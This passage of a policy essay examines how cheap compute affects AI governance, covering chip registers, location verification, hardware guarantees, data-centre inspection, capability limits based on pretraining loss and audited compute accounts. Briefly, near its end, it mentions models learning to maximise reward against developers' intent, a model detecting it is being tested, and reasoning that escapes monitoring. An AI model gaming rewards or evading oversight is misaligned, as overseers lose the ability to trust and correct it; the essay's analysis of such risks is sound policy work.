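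Training the same model takes at least a hundred times as many chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. If Moonshot trained it on 18.75 trillion tokens, the amount planned for Marin, training would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at six operations per active parameter per token, not counting any reinforcement learning. Finishing in 90 days would take about 1,700 B200s running at 40% of their peak speed, or 3,100 at the 21.5% that Wojdyla reports for Marin.

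In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), Hall planned to train the model for about three months. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the project is using eleven Nvidia systems. Each has 72 GPUs, for a total of 792. At 8 bits per parameter, the finished model could fit in the memory of three B200 GPUs.

The gap is so wide because training processes trillions of tokens, while one user needs only a few thousand or million. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, a third of what training takes. On the assumptions above, a user of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to process 56 trillion tokens to use as much compute as training did.

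### What changes when a developer releases the weights

Before a model is released, a government that wants to prevent misuse can focus on the developer and its large cluster. After release, anyone with enough memory can run the model, and a limit on training doesn't affect them. By the end of 2026, the world may have enough chips for about 1.4 million clusters as powerful as sixteen B200s, compared with 66,000 clusters at the BIS limit. Barnett considers it far easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to police its use, partly because nobody can verify that every copy has been deleted.

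Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect some people to keep small amounts of unregistered compute under any international agreement. They argue that governments could still control the most powerful models, which pose the greatest risks. That is reasonable as long as the weights of those models stay private. A few unregistered chips become much more useful if someone publishes or steals the weights of a dangerous model.

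Kryś and colleagues point out that releasing weights does not give everyone the same power. Sixteen chips can serve one small team, but running thousands of agents at once still takes a large cluster, which regulators can find. Controlling inference compute is therefore better at limiting the scale of misuse than at preventing individual cases.

A developer can try to make a model safer before releasing it. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. The model kept most of the ability, and people who download it can train it further.

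### Getting more from a model by running it longer

A small cluster can also make a model more capable than it first appears. The user can let the model reason longer before it answers, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Both are forms of inference scaling, which means using more compute when running a model to get better answers.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave an open-weight DeepSeek model real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each. When it made 250 attempts per bug, at least one was correct for 56% of the bugs. Each doubling of compute therefore added about five percentage points on average. The gain is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked, for example by running the program's tests. Picking the best attempt is much harder for tasks that have no such test, such as writing a business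 plan.

At Moonshot's price of $10 per million output tokens, 250 attempts of 50,000 tokens each would cost $125. Somebody with sixteen chips could do the same work privately, but more slowly than a company with thousands. Barnett notes that if a dangerous result takes a very large amount of inference, only big clusters will be able to produce it, and governments may already be monitoring those. This is less reassuring if an attacker has no deadline, since a small cluster can keep running for months.

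### Distillation

Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model, to train a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which is about 21 times larger. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the smaller model, it scored 47%.

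This takes little compute. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s could finish in about six days, for roughly $4,300 at Runpod's October price. Buying that many tokens from Moonshot would cost about $80,000, so the examples would cost far more than the training.

The calculation leaves out most of the compute behind the result. Alibaba had already trained the smaller model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek had built R1. Distillation lets people with small clusters benefit from other developers' large training runs, but it does not replace those runs. It works best for skills that the larger model can demonstrate in its answers.

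A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for customers who buy outputs on this scale, but a user with an open-weight model can generate the examples privately.

### Do defenders with more compute stay ahead?

Large developers can use all of these techniques too, with many more chips. Kryś and colleagues expect them to quickly adopt any useful innovation from decentralised training and keep their lead. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. Sixteen B200s would need more than 40 years to do it once. If companies and governments use such a lead for defence, the argument goes, they can find and fix weaknesses before people with small clusters can exploit them.

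The argument is strongest where the two sides compete directly. If a bank screens payments with a better model than the fraudsters have, it will probably catch most of them, and it can improve its model when they improve theirs.

It fails when an attacker needs only a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to make a dangerous pathogen. A company with a better model might help design a vaccine, but people would still have to test and manufacture it and vaccinate the public while the disease spread.

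Attackers also have an advantage in such cases because defenders have to stop all of them, including groups they have never heard of. If 1,000 groups can run a dangerous model, and each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 63%.

The length of defenders' head start also matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On rebuilding whole programs, it scored only 31.5%, against 65.0% for a commercial rival. Defenders therefore have almost no lead over anyone with two servers on some tasks, but may have a lead of months on others.

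Even a long lead protects people only if somebody repairs the systems they use. A hospital in Nairobi may run old software that its maker no longer updates, and its staff may have no access to the models that could find the flaws. Wider access to compute would help, because a Kenyan security team with the same sixteen chips as an attacker could search the hospital's systems for weaknesses first.

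## Would controls on chips and factories survive cheap compute?

A limit set as a fixed amount of compute restricts less each year, as algorithms improve and a dollar buys more operations. Governments could also record who owns each chip, check where it is, build rules into it or restrict the machines that make it. These controls depend on chips being traceable or on production staying concentrated, and falling prices do not directly change either. Some of these controls do not exist yet, and they could still fail for other reasons.

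*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings come from published research, not new tests, and follow the more cautious source where two disagree. The table gives the ratings for the main mechanisms and adds what each relies on.

| Control | Readiness in April 2026 | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Usable now | Access to the sites |
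| Restricting chipmaking machines | Usable now | Few makers |
| Register of individual chips | Near-term | Few factories, honest owners |
| Locating chips with software | Near-term | Chips that stay online |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | Redesigned chips |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Needs research and development | Redesigned chips, trust between countries |
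| Several governments approving each training run | Speculative | All of the above |

The controls that governments could use soon mostly track where chips are. An international treaty would depend more on controls that monitor or limit what chips compute, which are the least developed.

### A register from factory to scrapping

A chip register would give every advanced chip an identity at the factory and require its owners to report when they sell, move or scrap it. In 2025 TechSpot reported that BIS, the US export-control agency, had no information on where chips were after their sale. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its AI chips in all its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

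Registering chips at the factory would be easier than identifying them later, because few factories make advanced chips. Fewer than two dozen plants could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Once chips are sold, smugglers might copy a serial number from one to another. Researchers have proposed identifying chips by tiny, random manufacturing differences instead, but this method needs more work.

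Checking what owners report is harder. An owner could secretly sell chips and keep listing them, or pretend to have scrapped them. Inspectors can catch large gaps by looking for a few chips chosen at random from the owner's list. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, the cloud company suspected of smuggling, it could not at first find about 50,000 of 136,000 chips. If that many really had been missing, an inspector who checked ten random chips would have had a 99% chance of discovering that at least one was missing, because 1 − (86,000 ÷ 136,000)^10 = 0.99. If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance.

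The number of chips inspectors must sample depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on how many the owner has. Cheaper chips would therefore add little to the cost of inspecting a large cloud company. Inspection costs would rise much more if thousands of small firms bought their own clusters, because inspectors would have to visit each one.

### Finding a chip by timing a signal

A regulator can also ask a chip where it is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

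maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore, and the landmark gets the chip's reply 8 milliseconds after sending a signal. If the signal travels through optical fibre, the chip is at most 800 kilometres from Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre and 17 even by a radio link at the speed of light. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can delay a reply from a chip that is where the company says it is. Using more landmarks narrows the possible area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

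Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 kilometres to the range. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, or a third of a millisecond of delay. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the data centres just across the Malaysian border.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, judged timing the most promising way to locate chips. It estimated that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years, about the price of thirty H100s. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that good accuracy worldwide would require fewer than 500 landmarks. FAI's *The Chip Security Act* reports that a small team built a prototype for the H100 in a few weeks with off-the-shelf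 software. The prototype is good evidence that the method works on honest owners' chips, but not that it would work against a smuggler trying to evade it.

A smuggler cannot make a signal travel faster than light, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could put the key in another device at the approved site, and that device would respond on time. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, and the regulator would then know that it had stopped responding but not where it was. Location checks also cannot show who is renting a chip, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur responds the same way whether its user is in Malaysia or in Beijing.

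### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers a free program, Fleet Intelligence, that checks the identity and location of its chips. The program uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the program for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. It also said that the program covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1% of the roughly ten million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025.

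The requirement has large gaps. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. The program relies on reports signed by the chip itself, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older H100. American companies are exempt, although analysts at SemiAnalysis believe the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips.

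Congress may soon impose a broader duty. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for any advanced AI chip sent abroad, on terms set by the Commerce Department. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to add the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott had not publicly supported the bills before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress still had to pass the package.

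*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and lets it choose software, hardware or periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that audits must be random or come at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do, or owners will prepare for them. This weakness is serious because an owner who knows the date of a visit can borrow enough chips to fill the racks, and random sampling of the chips will then find nothing wrong.

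### Chips that enforce agreed rules

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would add a second chip to supervise the AI chip. This "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip inside a sealed case, and every instruction and piece of data would pass through it. It could count operations, record which data a developer trained on and block work that breaks an agreed rule. Governments could, for example, agree to block any training run above 10^26 FLOP unless a majority of them approved it. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the AI chip.

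Nobody has a working flexHEG that could do all this. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to handle only simpler rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls of this kind, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. By that estimate, if the companies started in December 2026, flexHEGs would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

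The price of these controls is uncertain, but Aarne and Petrie use 5% of the chip's cost as an illustration, or $1,700 for a $34,000 H100. If chips became much cheaper and the sealed case did not, that percentage would rise. Passing all data through a second processor could also slow the AI chip down, and nobody has published a good estimate of the slowdown.

Countries would also have to trust a device that a rival may have designed. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a flaw in a physical case would be even harder to spot. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments develop the device together and publish the design. If they don't trust each other enough for that, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. The extra processor might raise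 the added cost to 10%.

Somebody could also tamper with the devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one in every 1,000 finished devices for tests. If a batch contains *n* compromised devices, the chance that testers examine at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Compromised devices | Chance of examining at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

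These tests would probably expose an attempt to train a large model secretly, because that takes thousands of chips. They would help little against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to copy a model's weights. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter chips after buying them, but it would have to work on each chip individually, which makes a secret cluster of thousands implausible.

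### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors could start checking large data centres before any of these chips exist. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, used existing research and 18 expert interviews to work out how rival states could do this. Operators would declare what they had run. Inspectors would have to establish that the declarations were true and complete, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. Six layers of verification would each provide separate evidence.

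| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Someone may have tampered with the chips, and insecure ones need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The most secure versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors repeat part of the declared work and compare the total with the power used | Researchers have not solved all the technical problems |
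| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Those who know may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The sensor layer works like a financial audit, comparing the training an operator declares with what its chips could have done. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the operator declares training runs totaling 2 × 10^25, a third of the capacity is unexplained. The chips may have been idle, which the power meters will show, or the operator may have trained an undeclared model at the European Union's threshold.

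Baker and colleagues think that staff programmes could begin with little preparation, but that states could probably cheat the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They call the six layers largely independent. If three independent layers each missed half of violations, together they would miss only one in eight. The three layers that depend on people may be less independent, because a government that can scare its engineers out of whistleblowing can also tell them what to say in interviews.

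Cheap chips would not undermine this scheme as long as large projects stayed in large data centres. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to protect everyone else's privacy, so it does not cover the sixteen chips that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Machines, memory and factories

Controls on chipmaking machines apply before there are any chips to track. Export restrictions on ASML's EUV machines are already in force. The MATCH Act, another bill in the defence package, would restrict older equipment from ASML and machines from Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules. According to Faisal, negotiators dropped a ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so companies could ask for American permission instead. Control over servicing gives a government some influence over machines a factory already owns. Such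 control is expensive for ASML, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

Chip factories are easier for governments to watch than data centres because there are so few of them. Satellite images show when a company builds one, and electricity use helps show whether it is running. Inspectors could also compare the factories' reported output with memory shipments. If the three makers of high-bandwidth memory shipped enough for five million AI chips and the world's factories reported making only four million, inspectors would know to look for the other million.

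These controls don't require chips to be expensive, but they would fail if China built its own advanced machines. Experts cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* disagree about how close China is to doing so. One describes Chinese chipmaking as generations behind in key areas, while another thinks Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. A game-theoretic study cited in the same paper also found that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's own industry.

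The outside forecast described earlier is that China will produce a commercial EUV machine in the late 2030s at the earliest. If companies started now, FlexHEGs could be widespread by 2034, only a few years earlier. If they started five years later, China might be able to supply the world with chips without FlexHEGs.

### Millions of chips already sold

A requirement for new chips doesn't affect old ones, and owners keep chips for a long time. Cloud companies were still renting out V100s in 2023, six years after Nvidia released them. The next table shows how much of the world's compute would still lack a new safety feature if every chip made after 2026 had it and owners scrapped none of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that exist at the end of that year.

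| Yearly growth in total compute | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (recent pace) | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% |

At the recent pace, chips with the feature would supply most of the world's compute within a year. That would be soon enough for rules about frontier models, which developers train on the newest chips. But the older chips would remain, and better algorithms will let their owners do more with them each year. Someone who wants to run a dangerous model on sixteen chips could still use old ones, even as their share of the world's compute shrinks.

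The reason compute becomes cheap also matters. If factories make far more chips, the new ones can all have the feature, but if demand collapses and cloud companies sell their old hardware, the cheap chips will lack it.

The problem is worse for FlexHEGs, which cannot start in 2026. Even if companies finished developing them in 18 months, another year and a half of growth at the recent pace would bring the stock of chips without them to about 210 million H100-equivalents.

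Other controls can cover chips already in use. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia could add location checks to many of them by updating their firmware, the software built into the chip. Operators would have to install the update, which smugglers would not do. Baker and colleagues say network taps and sensors could also be fitted to existing data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose registering older AI chips so that nobody could quietly collect enough of them for a large cluster. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards.

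If 72% of the world's compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, other countries will have chips equivalent to roughly 9 million H100s at the end of 2026. The Chip Security Act may not cover most of these chips. The House version applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip already installed in Malaysia would seem to be exempt until its owner sold it.

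### Objections from chipmakers and importing countries

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's requirements for location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has since made its own location software compulsory for some customers, so it is no longer believable that the checks are infeasible, though calling them untested is fairer, at least against determined smugglers. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the industry wants proof at global scale before any requirement, and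 that only a requirement would produce tests on that scale.

Security is a more serious concern, because hackers might exploit any new way of communicating with a chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that checking a chip's location by timing a signal does not require a backdoor. Data-centre chips already report their temperature and power use, so a location check would add little to what they send. This argument applies to location software but not to flexHEGs, which can block a chip's work and would be a valuable target for hackers.

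Importing countries have reason to fear that a foreign government could switch off their chips. Foster's original plan, as Reuters described it, would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. IAPS also suggests that regulators could one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. The draft examined in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* bans features that disable a chip without due process and leaves more intrusive measures to a later study. But Congress can change a law, and a Brazilian hospital that depends on American chips has no say in that, so it would be safer with chips that had no off-switch.

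The proposed solution for flexHEGs is to require several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as one way to make such controls politically acceptable, but notes that nobody has implemented a detailed design. It adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has no power of its own to shut down a member's reactors remotely.

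Location data could also become a form of surveillance. Knowing which country a chip is in reveals little about its user, and the bill would let the Commerce Department use on-site audits instead for chips that owners keep offline. But Fleet Intelligence also monitors the condition of a customer's chips, and Nvidia has not said whether US officials could see any of the data outside an audit. A program that reported only a chip's identity and location would be easier for a foreign government to accept.

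Nvidia also worries that distrustful customers will buy from someone else. For sellers in South-East Asia, delays are a more immediate problem. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He said honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements, and that the new rules risked "vilifying an entire region". He was still willing to install the tracking software if it helped his customers get their chips approved.

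## What can be governed without relying on scarce compute?

Export licences, chip registers and location checks all act on chips. Governments can also regulate the companies that develop AI, how those companies use their compute and what their models can do, or protect the places where a misused model would do damage. In principle, none of this requires compute to be expensive. The hard case is a group that no regulator has heard of, which buys a cheap second-hand cluster and trains or downloads a dangerous model.

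### Rules for companies

A law can cover a developer because of its size, regardless of how much compute it uses in any one training run. Without its compute threshold, California's law would cover Anthropic because of its revenue, however efficiently it trained its models. A test based on research spending would also cover a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing. If a law covered every company that spent $1 billion a year on AI research, the largest developers would stay covered as algorithms improved, because they would probably spend the savings on more experiments. But the law would not cover a rival that reached the same capability on a total budget of $100 million.

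Rules that apply to companies can also cover models that a developer never releases. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, while its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A law that applied only to releases would not have covered the stronger model.

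Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to cover internal models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described in more detail:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
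- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
- Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
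- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Anthropic has started doing some of this voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to improve future ones, although Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the law. It also postponed its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. In October 2026 it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

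Parts of the outline are already law in California and New York, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, but regular risk reports and independent evaluators would be new. Mandatory testing also can't start until there are agreed tests and qualified testers. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar criticism of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation. It said the plan reads like a list of obligations but is actually a sequence with unstated prerequisites.

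Someone also has to decide when a model is too dangerous. A confidential Anthropic proposal would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Evaluators can count the software flaws a model exploits in a test, but to turn that count into deaths or dollars, they have to guess who will use the model and how well the targets are defended.

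These measures may not become law soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any bill they passed.

Amodei's plan also relies more on scarce compute than it appears to. When critics object that American rules would let China catch up, he answers that the United States should combine those rules with strong export controls and limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. If China had plenty of chips, American companies would give up more of their lead by slowing down, and Congress would find it harder to make them do so.

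Amodei argues for binding rules because a single company that refuses to cooperate could put the public at risk. The government can enforce a law against such a company if it knows the company exists. An evaluator cannot work inside a company that nobody has identified, and a small group with its own cluster has no revenue to report.

### Limits based on what a model can do

A capability limit would apply equally to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and one trained with 10^27. Such a limit is attractive now that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's compute threshold, but companies disagree about how to measure capability.

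On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare how well their models predict text after the initial stage of training, before reinforcement learning. The test uses text the model has not seen, divided into *N* tokens. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of *p_1*, *p_2* and so on, then:

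loss = −(ln *p_1* + ln *p_2* + … + ln *p_N*) ÷ *N*

A model that always gave the correct token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity expresses the same result on a different scale.

Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is useful for this because it keeps falling, whereas models soon get nearly everything right on ordinary tests, which then stop showing progress. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

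OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If regulators set a limit 0.05 below the loss of the best current model, developers would take more than two years to reach it at the old rate and less than four months at the new one.

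The new rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted it, but noted that OpenAI had admitted to using only a small amount of test data.

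Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with its own loss figures. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The table shows some of both companies' results.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
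| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 (OpenAI) | 0.732 | not available |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 (Anthropic) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

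Anthropic's lower loss values are not necessarily better than OpenAI's, because each company uses its own data and units, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out. Setting one limit for both companies would first require a shared test. The capability scores are more comparable, although Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public ones.

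Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

He also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse than it should. They could change how training winds down, or train the model partly on a different objective, without hurting the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so companies would lose almost nothing by doing this. But a company that wanted a worse capability score would have to weaken its product or lie about the results.

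Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a badly designed reward can train a model to maximise its score at the expense of what its developers want. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models on an automated audit of bad behaviour, in which lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. He called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to detect that it was being tested. Four models from one company are weak evidence that larger pretrained models are safer. There is also some evidence against this, since OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

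*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to another problem that Anthropic raised. Developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods, and might then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki had already proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. His proposal does not obviously favour Anthropic, since on the published scores a limit of 178 would have stopped Claude Fable 5.2 and allowed GPT-6.2 Astra.

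A capability limit nominally applies to developers of every size, but a regulator needs access to a model to test it. Anyone can test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but by the time a regulator does, thousands of people may have downloaded it. If a small group trains a model on its own cluster and tells nobody, the regulator won't know there is a model to test.

### Audited accounts of compute use

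Companies could also slow down by giving less of their compute to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish accounts of how they use their chips and have an independent auditor check those accounts. The companies would then move compute away from "capabilities" research, meaning anything that helps make models more capable.

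A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, the chip type, the hours used and whether the results feed into training. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and have AI and human reviewers classify the jobs. It might publish the totals every two weeks. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an invented company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
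|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems make AI research much faster. This estimate is from the version on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

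A simple calculation gives a similar delay. In the example, capabilities work takes 66% of compute before the change, so a 15% cap would cut its compute by a factor of 4.4. If a company's total compute quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's recently did, its capabilities work would be back to its original amount of compute in about 13 months. If total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's stock of chips, this would take about 19 months.

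This assumes that progress depends on the amount of research compute, that every leading company takes part, and that researchers do not learn to get more from each experiment. The delay could be shorter, because Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied needed very little compute. Abundance would also weaken the cap, because 15% of a growing total is a growing amount. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold research compute steady. Larsen and Dean expect that a year would not be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and want governments to use it to agree on stricter rules.

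Companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They could do research on outside chips that never appeared in the accounts, or label capabilities research as safety work. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classified as harmless, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute classified as harmless went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If the share was 1%, the chance would be 26%. Reviewers would still have to recognise it, which is difficult because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

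Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail under this pressure, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the accounts first in the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements have more serious consequences.

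Unlike most controls on AI, this one could make compute easier to get. In the example, customers' share rises from about a fifth to half, so prices might fall even while research slowed. But the accounts would cover only companies the auditors knew about. Inspectors with a nearly complete register of chips might notice if a large cluster was missing from the accounts, but would probably not notice if sixteen chips were.

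### Protection where the harm would happen

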